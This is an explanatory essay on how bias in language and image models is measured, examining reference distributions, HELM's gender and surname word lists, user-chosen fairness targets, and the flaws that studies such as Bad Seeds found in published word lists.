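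None of the eight tests shows which reference is right. The sensitivity test varied several choices but not the reference, even though the researchers say the reference determines what bias means. Correlations could not have identified the right reference either. If a researcher scores each profession by its female share minus 0.5, replacing 0.5 with 0.4 raises every score by 0.1 and leaves every correlation unchanged. The tests therefore support the measurement of the observed shares, but an evaluator still needs a separate argument for the reference.

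Leaving the reference open lets researchers compare one stage of a model with another, as Bommasani and Liang did with GPT-2's training data, its internal representations and 250,000 texts it had generated. They found that the representations were more gender-biased than the training data, but most of the increase did not appear in the generated texts. With equal shares as the only reference, they would have had to work out these differences indirectly.

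In the published version of the paper, Bommasani and Liang (2024) warn against training a model to lower its bias score, because they doubt this would make the model less harmful. Their test of embeddings gives some support for that doubt. All eight attempts to remove bias lowered the measure they targeted, but six increased bias as measured by DivDist and one left it unchanged.

### Letting the user set the target

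*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes software that lets people who use image generators choose the target, which can be equal shares, the shares in a particular country or the world, or any other mix. A prompt such as "a full color headshot of a doctor" leaves the doctor's race open, just as a request for a story does. If the target depends on statistics, the software gets each group's share, the sources and a confidence score from a language model (GPT-4o in the tests). For doctors, one example gave 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. The software then divides the images among more specific prompts, so a set of 50 would include about 28 made from "a doctor who is White".

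Nizam and Davis tested this on 30 occupations. For each one, they made 50 images with the plain prompt and 50 with each of three targets. The first target gave equal shares to every group that the language model had listed, and the second lay halfway between equal shares and the shares it had looked up. The third gave most of the images to one group, to see whether the software would follow an extreme instruction. They then measured skin tone in the images, because race can't be read reliably from a face, and calculated:

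alignment error = (p₁ − r₁)² + (p₂ − r₂)² + (p₃ − r₃)²

The three groups are light, medium and dark skin, each with a reference share of one third. With the equal-shares target, the average error on the main generator, a version of Stable Diffusion, fell from 0.129 to 0.030. For high-status jobs such as judge and surgeon, the share of images showing the two darkest of six skin types rose from under 2% to 30%. The method also worked on three other generators.

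The software also followed the extreme target. When Nizam and Davis asked for high-status workers who were 80% Black, 86% of the images had the darkest skin type. They don't claim that any target is correct, and they acknowledge that someone could use the system to exclude a group.

The system is less transparent about targets based on statistics. Users set those targets in racial categories, but the software measures the result in skin tones, and the two don't correspond exactly. Nizam and Davis therefore report only the direction of the change for these targets. A user who asks for the real mix of American doctors can see which mix the software requested, but not how close the images came to it. Even the equal-shares result has this problem, because a group with equal numbers of White, Asian, Black and other doctors won't necessarily be evenly split between light, medium and dark skin.

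When the language model finds no reliable statistics, the software falls back on equal shares of the six skin types, about 16.7% each, unless the user specifies otherwise. For prompts about a smiling or friendly person, over 80% of the original images had one of the two lightest skin types, and the fallback made the six types nearly equal. Equal shares are therefore still the default where there is least evidence for any target.

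The fallback also depends on the designers' judgement, made before any user chooses a target, about which statistics are acceptable. Nizam and Davis apply it to "a person suspected of a crime", although arrest records exist, because those records reflect policing patterns and other systemic factors. That is a good reason not to use arrest records as a target, but labour statistics also reflect unequal opportunities, and the system lets users adopt those.

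### Calibrating against a chosen baseline

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SAGED*, let users choose the baseline in tests of how positively or negatively a model writes about different groups. They define bias as a departure from "what is deemed normal". In their example, a model that describes low-quality pears as worse than high-quality apples need not be biased against pears. The user supplies a baseline text, which comes from Wikipedia by default, and the software scores it with the same tool that it uses on the model's answers:

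calibrated score = score of the answer − score of the baseline text

The subtraction also corrects for some faults in the scoring tool, which may rate a sentence as more negative just because it names a certain country. To test this, Guan and colleagues had GPT-4o write an article about an invented country, then replaced the country's name with that of each G20 member. Only the name changed, so the texts should have received the same positivity score, but their scores differed slightly.

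Four small models from 2024 then answered 75 questions about each country. For each model, the team calculated the share of answers about each country that were more positive than average, and divided the lowest share by the highest. They treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of bias, following a rule of thumb from American hiring guidelines. Mistral's model scored 0.81 before calibration and 0.78 after, so it went from passing to failing. With 75 answers per country, changing two or three answers can be enough to produce that difference.

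Using the same article for every country assumes that a model should write equally positively about all of them. All four models were among their most negative about Russia and Saudi Arabia, and Guan and colleagues count this as bias. Someone who used recent news about each country as the baseline might count part of the difference as normal, as with the low-quality pears. SAGED allows either choice, but its calibration can't show which is right.

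### Choosing the reference after seeing the results

Zheng and colleagues name Nizam and Davis among researchers who specify a target and steer a model towards it without explaining why that target is the right one. Zheng and colleagues want an evaluator to argue for a target premise by premise, and choosing one from a menu requires no argument. Every score needs a reference, but that doesn't make all references equally good. If any reference were acceptable, a developer could use the model's own output as the reference, and every model would score 0.

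A more practical danger is that a developer will measure the output first and then pick the closest respectable reference. Zheng and colleagues list three possible references for women's share of American chief executives: 33.0% (women's share of people in the job), 49.8% (women's share of residents) and 50.0% (equal shares). Here is how two imaginary models would score by total variation distance.

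| Model | Women among the chief executives it invents | Distance from job share | Distance from resident share | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 0.020 | 0.148 | 0.150 |
| B | 52% | 0.190 | 0.022 | 0.020 |

The developer of each model can truthfully report a score of 0.02 and describe the other model as at least seven times as biased. If a model's share lies between the job share and equal shares, a developer who can choose either one as the reference never has to report more than 0.085. This choice helps the developer less when the output is far from every candidate reference. Zheng and colleagues found shares of at least 77%, which are at least 0.27 away from the closest of the three references.

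One remedy is to choose the reference before measuring. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial in advance so that they can't later switch to one that looks better. An evaluator could publish the groups, the word lists, the reference and the reasons for them before generating any text. A developer who has already run private tests or knows how the previous version behaved could still choose a favorable reference. Developers have less room to do this when an outside evaluator sets one reference for all models. A shared default such as HELM's already has that advantage, but a reference chosen early can still be a bad one.

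Evaluators can also report scores against several references, or publish the observed shares so that readers can apply their own. If one model makes 60% of its chief executives women and another makes 80%, the first is closer to all three references above, so the ranking doesn't depend on which one is chosen. For models A and B it does, and readers can see that if they have all the scores. But someone still has to decide which references to include, and a developer who wants to change a model's output needs a single target.

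A third possibility is to let the people affected help choose the reference. Nizam and Davis let the user decide, but the user may not belong to the groups shown or to the audience. An advertiser who sets the mix of groups for a campaign, for example, decides how viewers will see their own groups represented. Zheng and colleagues cite the view, from research on participation, that principles of fairness should stay open to challenge by people with a stake in them.

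Participation raises its own problems. The organisers have to decide who is affected, which is much like deciding whose population counts, and a majority vote could override the small groups that a test for erasure is meant to protect. Participants may also say that how a model portrays them matters more than how often it mentions them. Bommasani and Liang recommend user studies that document the harms of a particular technology in a particular setting. Such findings would give participants something more concrete to discuss than a list of possible distributions.

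## Which groups are counted, and surnames as a stand-in for race

A reference distribution can only give shares to groups that a researcher has listed. HELM's lists leave out Black and non-binary people, so its scores can't measure their absence from model output, and replacing equal shares with census shares wouldn't change that.

Because of this gap, a mistake can improve a model's score. Suppose a model writes about a non-binary musician. If it correctly uses *they* throughout, the text adds nothing to the count, because *they* is on neither of HELM's gender lists. If it wrongly writes *she*, each *she* counts as a mention of a woman. In output with more male words than female ones, the error moves the score closer to 0.

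Liang and colleagues say that they measure "binary gender bias" and encourage others to study more groups. They also released all the text the models generated, so anyone can recount it with longer word lists. Elsewhere in the benchmark, one fairness test swaps gendered pronouns for gender-neutral ones and checks whether a model still answers correctly.

Counting neutral pronouns is harder than swapping them, because *they* usually refers to several people. A third list containing *they* would count references to groups of people as references to non-binary people. This limits the method, but it is no reason to think that non-binary people matter less when measuring erasure.

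### How three races became the standard

HELM's racial lists come from research with a different purpose. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, studied how American writing associated groups with jobs and personality traits over the 20th century. They used surnames because their method, word embeddings, required words that would stand for each ethnic group in books from every decade.

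In the first version of the paper, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) explain how they picked the names. They started with a breakdown of American surnames by ethnicity that two journalists, Chalabi and Flowers, had compiled for the news site FiveThirtyEight. The selection had two steps:

1. For each group, take the 50 surnames with the highest percentage of members of that group, considering only the 5,000 most common surnames in the country. Add the 50 surnames that the largest number of group members have.
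2. From these, keep the 20 that appear most often in a collection of books and other historical texts.

The procedure gave usable lists for White, Hispanic and Asian Americans. For Black Americans it gave almost the same names as for White Americans, and most people with those names were White. Garg and colleagues therefore left Black Americans out of the analysis. In the published version, they call the omission unfortunate and attribute it to the large overlap between common Black and White surnames.

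Their selection rule helps explain the overlap. If one surname is shared by 600,000 people, 60% of them White, and another by 20,000 people, 97% of them White, the second is much better evidence that someone is White. But the first belongs to 360,000 White people and probably appears in far more books. The second step favours common names like this one. Many of the most common English surnames are common among both Black and White Americans, so the rule will tend to select the same names for both groups.

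Later researchers kept the three groups. Bommasani and Liang used them to test DivDist, and noted in a footnote that categories such as race and gender are the subject of "abundant disagreement". HELM's lists come from a 2020 paper by Bommasani and colleagues, who had taken them from Garg and colleagues and from Bolukbasi and colleagues. Where Liang and colleagues print the lists, they don't explain why there is none for Black people.

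Garg and colleagues listed 20 surnames for each group. HELM also has 20 each for White and Asian people, but only 16 for Hispanic people, leaving out Ruiz, Alvarez, Vargas and Mendoza. A model that wrote each of HELM's 56 surnames equally often would therefore give Hispanic people only 16/56 of the mentions, or about 29%, and would score 0.048 instead of 0. In both the 2017 paper and HELM, the female list has *femen* where the male list has *males*, apparently by mistake.

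The LangFair toolkit still has three races. CVS Health's *langfair.constants.word_lists*, the documentation page for its lists, credits Garg and colleagues and says CVS Health adapted the file from HELM. It describes the surnames as the "most common names for each race". That isn't quite how Garg and colleagues chose them, and the page doesn't explain why one of the largest racial groups in the United States is missing.

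This kind of reuse is common. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and found that seven had reused lists from earlier bias research. They warn that researchers often adopt a list simply because someone has published it before. Liang and colleagues cite Antoniak and Mimno's advice as their reason for printing HELM's lists in full, which lets readers notice the gaps. But Antoniak and Mimno also ask researchers to document why they chose the words and how they define the concept behind them.

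### How badly surnames separate Black and White Americans

Antoniak and Mimno measured how well pairs of published lists separate the groups that they are supposed to represent. They trained word embeddings on Wikipedia articles and took the difference between the average vectors of the two lists as a direction. They then ranked every word in the vocabulary by how closely it pointed in that direction and calculated:

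separation = | average rank of the words on list A − average rank of the words on list B |

They rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1 and averaged it over 20 resampled versions of the text. A score near 1 means the two lists lie at opposite ends of the vocabulary.

| Pair of lists | Examples from the first list | Examples from the second list | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Caucasian, by group terms | asian, asia, china | caucasian, white, america | 0.910 |
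| Female and male relatives | sister, mother, aunt | brother, father, uncle | 0.909 |
| Asian and Chinese surnames | cho, wong, tang | chung, liu, wong | 0.110 |
| Black and White surnames | harris, robinson, howard | harris, nelson, robinson | 0.050 |

The Black and White surname lists hardly separate, partly because both contain *harris* and *robinson*, and a shared word has the same rank on both lists. Antoniak and Mimno conclude, as Garg and colleagues had, that the available census data can't distinguish some American racial categories.

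They measured this in embeddings, but shared names cause an even simpler problem when counting words, because each *Harris* would add one mention to both groups. If the lists were identical, the two groups would always have equal counts, so no model could appear to favour either.

HELM avoids double counting by having no Black list, but it keeps *harris*, *robinson*, *williams* and *jackson* on the White one. Suppose a model writes a set of stories containing 100 mentions from each of the three racial lists. Each group has a third of the mentions, so the score is 0. If 40 of the White mentions are of *Jackson*, and the Jacksons are a Black family, the stories have 60 mentions of White characters and 40 of Black ones, but HELM counts all 100 as White.

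Suppose a newer version of the model writes the same stories without the Jacksons. The White count falls to 60 out of 260, a share of 0.231, and the score rises to 0.103. A researcher who looked at the shares would conclude that the model had begun to underrepresent White people, when it had actually removed every Black character. Removing Black characters can therefore change HELM's race score, but only by lowering the count for another group.

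Dividing each mention between groups, as Shieh and colleagues did with first names, wouldn't solve the problem. If half of all Americans named Jackson were Black and half White, this method would count 20 mentions of Black characters in the first version of the stories, when there were actually 40. The split is right only if the Jacksons in the model's stories have the same racial mix as those in the country.

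First names separate Black and White Americans better than surnames do in some cases. *Tanisha*, *Lakisha* and *Latoya* appear on one of the African American lists that Antoniak and Mimno collected. HELM's fairness tests swap first names between races, using names from a 2017 study by Caliskan and colleagues that compared European American with African American names. But a count of distinctive names would miss every Black character named James or Michelle. It would measure how often a model uses distinctively Black names, which is narrower than how often it writes about Black people.

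### What else a surname count picks up

Some listed surnames are also ordinary words or place names. HELM's lists are in lower case, so a counter has to ignore capitalization to find any names. It will then count *Hong Kong* as a mention of an Asian person, and *Santa Cruz* or the Saudi city of Medina as a mention of a Hispanic one. Garg and colleagues had this problem with *smith*, which was on their list of occupations. It was the occupation most closely associated with White surnames because it is itself a common White surname, so they excluded it from their statistical tests.

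Other surnames are also first names. *Taylor*, *Scott*, *Allen*, *Lewis*, *Martin* and *Nelson* are on the White list, and *Kim* is on the Asian list. If a story has a White woman named Kim, the counter records an Asian person each time her name appears.

Famous people can distort the count further, especially in news summaries, where writers usually refer to people by surname. HELM would count Serena Williams and Michael Jackson as White, and Nelson Mandela too, because of his first name. A summary of an article about North Korea may mention Kim Jong Un several times, which reflects the news that day more than how the model treats Asian people. In some of HELM's tasks, models wrote so few listed surnames that one famous person could determine the score.

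The link between names and groups also changes over time. Liang and colleagues, whose fairness tests use surnames from Garg and colleagues, point out that immigration, changing customs and laws such as the Chinese Exclusion Act alter who has which name, so a list may not suit texts from another period. They add that surname lists deal poorly with people who change their names when they marry. If a woman named Chen marries a man named Johnson and takes his name, the counter will then classify her as White.

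### American categories in other countries

One of HELM's summarisation tasks uses BBC articles, but its lists describe American surnames. Williams, Jones and Lewis are common names in Wales, and a Spanish footballer named Torres would count as Hispanic, although that category describes a minority in the United States. Many Filipinos have Spanish surnames because Spain colonised the Philippines, so a character from Manila named Cruz would count as Hispanic, not Asian. Equal shares for three American groups would make little sense in a story set in Beijing, where nearly everyone might have a name from the Asian list.

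Antoniak and Mimno identify this as a general weakness of lists based on government population data. Such lists tend to centre on the United States, even when the text comes from elsewhere. They also rely on official records, which may not represent every group equally well and which some groups may not trust.

Racial categories vary even within the United States, which HELM's three fixed lists don't reflect. In the 2000 census, the third-largest racial group was "some other race", made up mainly of people who identified as Hispanic or Latino in 2010. The census distinguishes Hispanic ethnicity from race, whereas HELM treats *Hispanic* as a race alongside *White* and *Asian*. Florida's voter registration records also treat Hispanic as one answer to a single question, and they group Indian Americans with Pacific Islanders. A Black Dominican American named Martinez could therefore be Black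 and Hispanic in the census but only Hispanic in HELM's count.

The Asian list covers some Asian groups better than others. Garg and colleagues describe the names as mainly Chinese, though the list also includes *khan*, *singh* and *shah*. It has no *Nguyen*, *Tran*, *Patel* or *Tanaka*. If a model stopped writing about Vietnamese and Japanese characters but still wrote about people named Wang and Chen, the Asian share could change little.

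### Whether a rough proxy is better than none

One argument for using surnames is that researchers often have no other way to measure racial bias. Generated stories seldom state a character's race, and names are among the few clues that a program can count easily. Antoniak and Mimno accept that researchers sometimes make simplifying assumptions of this kind to study biases that would otherwise go unexamined, but ask them to weigh and document the drawbacks.

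Researchers have found real patterns using surnames. Garg and colleagues found that the adjectives most closely associated with Asian surnames in 1910 included *barbaric*, *monstrous* and *cruel*, while those in 1990 included *inhibited*, *passive* and *sensitive*. They also compared the associations of Chinese surnames with surveys from 1933 to 1969 in which Princeton students chose the traits they thought typical of Chinese people. The survey answers accounted for about 15% of the variation in the associations, and changes in the answers over that period accounted for about 47% of the variation in how the associations changed.

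The evidence is stronger for some groups than for others. Garg and colleagues compared surname associations with the 2010 census and found that the associations explained about 28% of the variation across occupations in the share of Hispanic workers relative to White workers, and 6.5% for Asian workers. They had no surname list for Black people, so they reported no result for Black workers.

Bommasani and Liang also argue for the lists on the grounds that their measures are not very sensitive to the exact words. When they cut each group's list to three words, the automatic text measure still had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the original scores. With five words it was 0.88. But because they tested this by removing words from the existing lists, the test can show whether a few names give much the same ranking as 20, but not whether all 20 are poor evidence of race or whether a whole group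 is missing.

These findings also concern associations and rankings, whereas a mention count must give accurate shares. A list that catches only a small fraction of a group's members can still show that the group's names tend to appear near certain adjectives. But if the Hispanic list catches one Hispanic character in ten and the White list catches three White characters in ten, the Hispanic share will appear to be 25% when the two groups are equal in number.

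The defence therefore works best for the modest claim that surnames can roughly indicate how often a model writes about some Hispanic and Asian Americans. If almost none of these names appear in a large set of American stories, that is worth investigating. But the defence doesn't justify calling the result a measure of racial bias in general. "Distance from equal shares among White, Hispanic and Asian surnames" would be a more accurate label, and readers would see at once that Black people are missing.

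### Criticism of the categories themselves

Some critics object to how researchers define the groups, so better word lists would not satisfy them. Antoniak and Mimno say that using names to stand for race, or reducing gender to two extremes, can distort the text under study and further entrench the categories. They cite work by Keyes and Larson on the mistakes and harms that can result from inferring gender from names. They also cite critics, including Hanna and colleagues (2020), who say that research on bias in machine learning has not engaged enough with sociology and critical race studies.

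A person's race can mean how they identify themselves, how other people see them or which ancestors they have, and these don't always agree. Census figures mostly record how people identify themselves. An invented character has no identity apart from the text, so representational harm depends mainly on what readers conclude from the text. Readers may conclude that a Mr Jackson is Black because of the way he talks about his family or because of where the story takes place, but counting surnames doesn't capture these cues.

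If researchers stopped sorting people into racial groups, they would avoid reinforcing the categories, but they could not show that a model leaves a group out. A researcher can use a category because people are treated differently based on it, without believing that it is natural or has fixed boundaries. Garg and colleagues took a similarly cautious position on gender. They acknowledged non-binary categories and the difference between sex and gender, but limited their analysis to men and women because of "technical limitations".

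### Justifying a choice of groups

Researchers choosing groups should say whose representation they are studying, because this limits which categories make sense. HELM's three races would be a poor choice for stories meant for children in Nigeria or Brazil.

The researcher should also explain why these categories matter for that use, and not just cite an earlier benchmark or a convenient list. HELM's formula works for any number of groups, but the researcher can only include those whose members they can recognise in the text.

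That limit may differ from group to group, so the researcher should list the groups that matter but that the method can't measure. For a surname count of American news summaries, the list would include Black, Native American and multiracial people, and people of Middle Eastern descent. The researcher could then measure some of these groups another way, for instance by having people read a sample of summaries and record each person's race where the text or public information identifies it. For invented characters, the researcher could prompt the model for each character's race, as Zheng and colleagues did. Both methods take more work than counting surnames, and the second measures the model's answers about race, which may differ from what its ordinary stories convey.

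## Whether the words stand for the group

Researchers disagree about whether counting words like *she* is good enough, even though gender should be the easiest case for a word list. *She* almost always refers to someone female, and writers use pronouns constantly, whereas surnames are poor evidence of race.

Supporters of word lists value them because anyone can inspect them. A list takes very little computation to run on millions of texts, gives the same count every time, and lets a researcher trace a surprising score to the word that caused it. Critics reply that the meaning of a word depends on its context, so a list misses many references to a group and counts words that don't refer to it. They would rather have people or a language model read the text and label each reference to a person.

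Two error rates decide how much this matters. Precision is the fraction of counted mentions that really refer to a member of the group. Recall is the fraction of real references that the counter finds. If the texts contain nᵢ references to group *i*, then:

counted mentions = nᵢ × recall / precision

The shares are therefore correct whenever recall divided by precision is the same for every group, even if the lists miss most references. To see how a difference in this ratio distorts the shares, suppose the texts refer to men 100 times and to women 100 times, and the lists match 90% of the references to men but only 60% of those to women, with no false matches. The measured shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the score against equal shares is 0.1 when it should be 0.

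### HELM's gender lists

HELM's two 20-word lists have almost the same structure.

| Type of word | Female list | Male list |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | she, her, hers, herself | he, him, his, himself |
| General nouns | woman, women, girl, girls, female, femen | man, men, boy, boys, male, males |
| Family terms | mother, daughter, sister, aunt, niece, and their plurals | father, son, brother, uncle, nephew, and their plurals |

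Someone may have produced the misprint *femen* by replacing *males* with *men* inside *females*. If HELM's code follows the printed list, the misprint lowers recall only for women. A sentence about 12 males and 12 females would then add one male mention and no female one. Both words are rare in stories but common in medical and biological writing, so the size of the error depends on the subject.

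*Her* corresponds to both *him* and *his*, as in "I saw her" and "I saw her car". This doesn't affect a count, because each list covers every form of its pronoun. It matters for software that swaps genders, which must replace *her* with either *him* or *his*, and for researchers who want lists of equal length. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, uses 21 words for each gender. The male list has *him* and *his* where the female list has only *her*, and the female list reaches 21 with *pregnant*, which has no male counterpart.

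Half the words on each of HELM's lists are family terms, but *wife* and *husband* are missing. "He thanked his wife" therefore adds two male mentions and no female one, even though it refers to a man and a woman. "She thanked her husband" produces the opposite error. These errors cancel out only if a model writes both kinds of sentence equally often, so they skew the count for a model whose main characters are mostly married men.

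Longer lists would catch more of these references. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) counts gendered words in model output using 139 masculine terms and 127 feminine ones, including titles, family terms and occupations. But a longer list includes more ambiguous words. The paper's masculine terms include *lord*, which can refer to God, and *king*, which can refer to a chess piece.

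### Words with more than one meaning

*Man* can mean a male person or humanity in general, and it is also a verb, as in "man the front desk". HELM counts all three as mentions of men. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert, 2026), which compares science fiction with general fiction, avoided part of this problem by labelling each use of *man* and *men* and removing the generic ones before the analysis.

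They then hid one word at a time and had RoBERTa, an older language model, predict the five most likely replacements. In general fiction, the model predicted masculine words 16.8% of the time when the hidden word was *woman* or *women*, but feminine words only 8.2% of the time when it was *man* or *men*. For *person* and *people*, it predicted masculine words about twice as often as feminine ones (14.9% against 7.5%). If readers' expectations follow the same pattern, a text with no gendered words may still lead them to picture men, and no gender list would detect it.

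Other masculine words have neutral uses too. *Transcending the "Male Code"* (2023) used a published list to count gendered words in two collections of conversational data. One collection had more feminine words than masculine ones (243 against 185), while the other, made up of conversations about films, had more than twice as many masculine words as feminine ones (6,693 against 3,154). But the paper notes that people often use *guy*, and perhaps *hero* and *actor*, without regard to gender, so some of the masculine words counted in the film conversations may not refer specifically to men.

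*They* is harder still because it can refer to several people, to someone whose identity is unknown ("someone left their umbrella"), or to a particular person who goes by that pronoun. Only the last use can identify a non-binary character. *ROBBIE* (2023) puts *they* and its variants in a separate list and counts the documents that contain at least one listed word. This stops a long story from outweighing a short one, but the count still mixes all three uses.

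*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tests how well people and language models tell these uses apart, and treats a difference of less than two percentage points in accuracy as negligible. A researcher would need to label the uses in this way before counting non-binary characters. A list of neutral nouns, such as the 112 terms in *Neuron-Level Interventions* (including *person*, *adult* and *child*), can't replace these labels, because it can show how much of a text leaves gender open but not whether anyone in it is non-binary.

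### The group that goes unnamed

Linguists call *male nurse* a marked form and plain *nurse* an unmarked one. The habit of naming only the unexpected group, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of counts like theirs, can reverse a result. Suppose a model writes 100 one-sentence texts about nurses. In 90, the nurse is a woman and the model writes "the nurse". In the other ten, it writes "the male nurse". Counting with HELM's lists gives ten male mentions and no female ones, so the association score for *nurse* is 0.5, the maximum. Because the score has no sign, a researcher who doesn't check the shares will probably take it for the usual stereotype of nurses as women, even though every mention counted was male.

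Counting pronouns reduces the error, because writers use them for both marked and unmarked people. If each text also contains one *she* or *he*, the count is 90 female mentions and 20 male ones. The female share is then 0.82, close to the true 0.9.

Pronouns don't mark most other attributes. Writers seldom describe a character as heterosexual or able-bodied, so a count that compares *gay* with *heterosexual* mostly measures which orientation writers think is worth mentioning. Writers may also treat being male as a default that needs no mention. When Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert hid the word *woman*, RoBERTa predicted words for a social category other than gender, such as race or religion, far more often than when they hid *man*.

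### What *Bad Seeds* tested

The most thorough study of word lists is *Bad Seeds*, in which Antoniak and Mimno calculated the separation score of 0.050 for the Black and White surname lists. They also traced the sources of the 178 lists in the 18 papers they examined. Several of those papers drew on more than one source.

| Source of the words | Papers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Texts under study | 7 | Unsuitable words get in unless someone cleans the list |
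| Earlier research on bias | 7 | Words may differ in frequency or meaning in the new texts |
| Social science | 6 | Researchers may trust a well-known list without testing it |
| Researchers' own choice | 5 | The list may reflect their social biases |
| Dictionaries and other word collections | 3 | Earlier checks may not hold for a new kind of text |
| Crowd workers | 2 | Popular stereotypes become part of the list |
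| Population statistics | 2 | The data are mostly American and may define groups crudely |

Some word lists already contained part of the association they were meant to test. A list of words for housework included *mom* and *mum*, so using it to test whether texts associate women with housework would give a partly circular result. A list for ugliness included *fat* and *wrinkled*. One published list for the female category contained *baker*, *nanny*, *librarians* and *socialite*.

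Antoniak and Mimno also identify less obvious causes of instability: how common the words are, their parts of speech, how many there are, how similar the two lists are in meaning, and how researchers pair the words. The pairing matters for methods that take the difference between the words in each pair, such as *man* and *woman* or *he* and *she*. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the gender pairs, the single strong gender direction disappeared.

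To test whether the choice of list could change a conclusion, they took six published lists of female words and imagined a scholar asking whether book reviewers write more negatively about women in some genres than in others. They trained word embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close each list was to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for romance but varied widely for history and biography, so some lists showed a large difference between the genres and others showed none.

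This experiment used embeddings, so its result doesn't transfer directly to counting. The method that compares average positions gives every word on a list equal weight, so one odd word can shift the result, whereas common words dominate a count. If a set of texts has 600 male pronouns and 400 female ones, the score is 0.100. Adding *duke*, which occurs six times, and *duchess*, which occurs twice, raises it only to 0.101. The order of the words doesn't affect a count.

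Gender counts that include pronouns should therefore be more stable than the experiment suggests. Lists for religion or age have no pronouns, so one or two common but ambiguous words could determine the score. Faults in how researchers define and copy their lists affect both methods equally. If *nanny* is on the female list, for example, a counter would record every male nanny as a woman.

Antoniak and Mimno advise researchers to trace where a list came from, read its words, test their frequency and other features, and compare the results with those from alternative lists. They also recommend publishing every list in full, with the reasons for it and a label that ties it to a particular experiment. While collecting the lists, they had found that some existed only inside software and that some projects gave contradictory versions, and they could not find the full list for one paper.

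Researchers still reprint lists with obvious mistakes. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) and *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) both include *mentleman* among their male words, and the 2024 list also includes *deer*, *beard* and *sperm*. The misspelling itself is harmless because nobody writes *mentleman*, but its appearance in both papers suggests that researchers copy words from earlier lists without reading them closely.

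*[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study. Antoniak and Mimno had published their word lists but not their code, so the team rewrote all the code and emailed Antoniak about missing details. They confirmed most of the results, including the wide variation between female lists, and checked the origins of the lists in all 18 papers.

Antoniak and Mimno found that when two lists are close in meaning, the direction between them captures less of the difference between the groups. They reported similar trends in all their text collections. Van der Togt and colleagues later tested this and found the trend in Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles but not in either set of book reviews. How well a list works can thus depend on the texts, so researchers have reason to test it on the kind of text they plan to measure.

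### Having a language model write the list

Görge and colleagues use a language model to propose words, which people then check. They object that existing lists are often short, cover only some groups, and include words such as *nurse* for women or *cow* and *bull* for gender. They set six criteria for choosing words. Some of the words below that fail these criteria are their examples, and others come from the lists already described.

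| Criterion | Example that fails |
|---|---|
| Names the group or one of its members | *beard* |
| Is spelled correctly | *femen* |
| Belongs to only one group | *man*, when it means humanity |
| Has no stereotyped association | *nurse*, as a female word |
| Is not a compound of a group word and a neutral word | *male developer*, because the software would count *male* again |
| Is not a proper name | *Jordan* |

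HELM's surname lists fail the last criterion completely. The procedure for making a new list has three steps:

1. The language model receives the criteria with good and bad examples, and writes a list for each group several times. Software merges these and removes duplicates.
2. Software counts how often each word occurs in a chosen collection of texts and drops any word that never occurs.
3. People check a fixed number of words per group, starting either with the most frequent or with those the model wrote first.

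Görge and colleagues use extra prompts to ask for missing counterparts, such as *groom* for *bride*, and missing plurals. They also suggest checking whether adding more words still changes the score. In their experiments, HELM's demographic representation score stabilized before they had added all the words, provided they added the most frequent ones first.

That result is useful because it leaves people fewer words to check, but a stable score can still be wrong. If half the uses of *man* in some texts refer to humanity, adding *nephew* and *duke* to the list won't reveal it. The check shows that the list is long enough to give a stable score. The score's accuracy depends on the human reviewers, who judge words in isolation.

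Görge and colleagues also decided not to divide each group's count by the number of words on its list, because English has more words for Christians than for Buddhists and they want the count to reflect that. They describe HELM as making this adjustment, although HELM's published formula doesn't include it. Another reason not to divide is that adding rare words to a group's list can lower its score even as the number of mentions found rises. If 20 words produce 1,000 mentions, the average is 50 per word. Adding 20 rare words that produce ten more mentions would cut the average to about 25.

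Matching words against a list cannot show that a word in one sentence refers to a group named in another. Görge and colleagues give the example of a stereotype about women drivers that begins with *woman* in one sentence and continues with *they* in another, so a reader needs both sentences to tell whom *they* refers to.

### Labelling references in context

Contextual labelling uses the words around a reference to assign it to a group. In *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for misgendering in long texts, a language model labels a text masculine, feminine, neutral, mixed or none, lists the terms that support the label, and gives a short reason. The researchers compare the model's labels with human ones. HELM's two lists have no equivalent of the labels neutral, mixed and none.

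Context is most needed in languages with grammatical gender, where every noun has a gender whether or not it refers to a person. In Spanish, for example, the word for "table" is feminine and the word for "car" is masculine. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 38% of the world's population speaks such a language.

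Translating HELM's lists into these languages would not work. Spanish *su* can mean "his" or "her", so it doesn't indicate gender. *Enfermera* means a female nurse, so the lists would need both forms of every occupation. In Czech, the verb may be the only clue to gender, because *napsal* ("he wrote") and *napsala* ("she wrote") don't need a pronoun.

Derner and colleagues had language models find the nouns and pronouns in each sentence, decide which ones refer to people, and give their grammatical gender. The team checked the results against 100 hand-labelled sentences in Spanish and 100 in Valencian, using the F1 score, which combines the two error rates:

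F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 0.90 in Spanish and 0.84 in Valencian. Derner and colleagues then used it on Spanish sentences that had English counterparts, and counted gendered words in the English sentences with lists of nine words per gender. In one sample of web text, there were 4.54 male references for every female one in Spanish but 1.07 in English. Measured against equal shares, these ratios give scores of 0.32 for Spanish and 0.02 for English, although the sentences have the same content.

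Derner and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The Spanish method counts every noun that refers to a person, so *profesores* (teachers) counts as male, whereas *teachers* isn't on either English list. The gap therefore reflects differences in both the languages and the methods.

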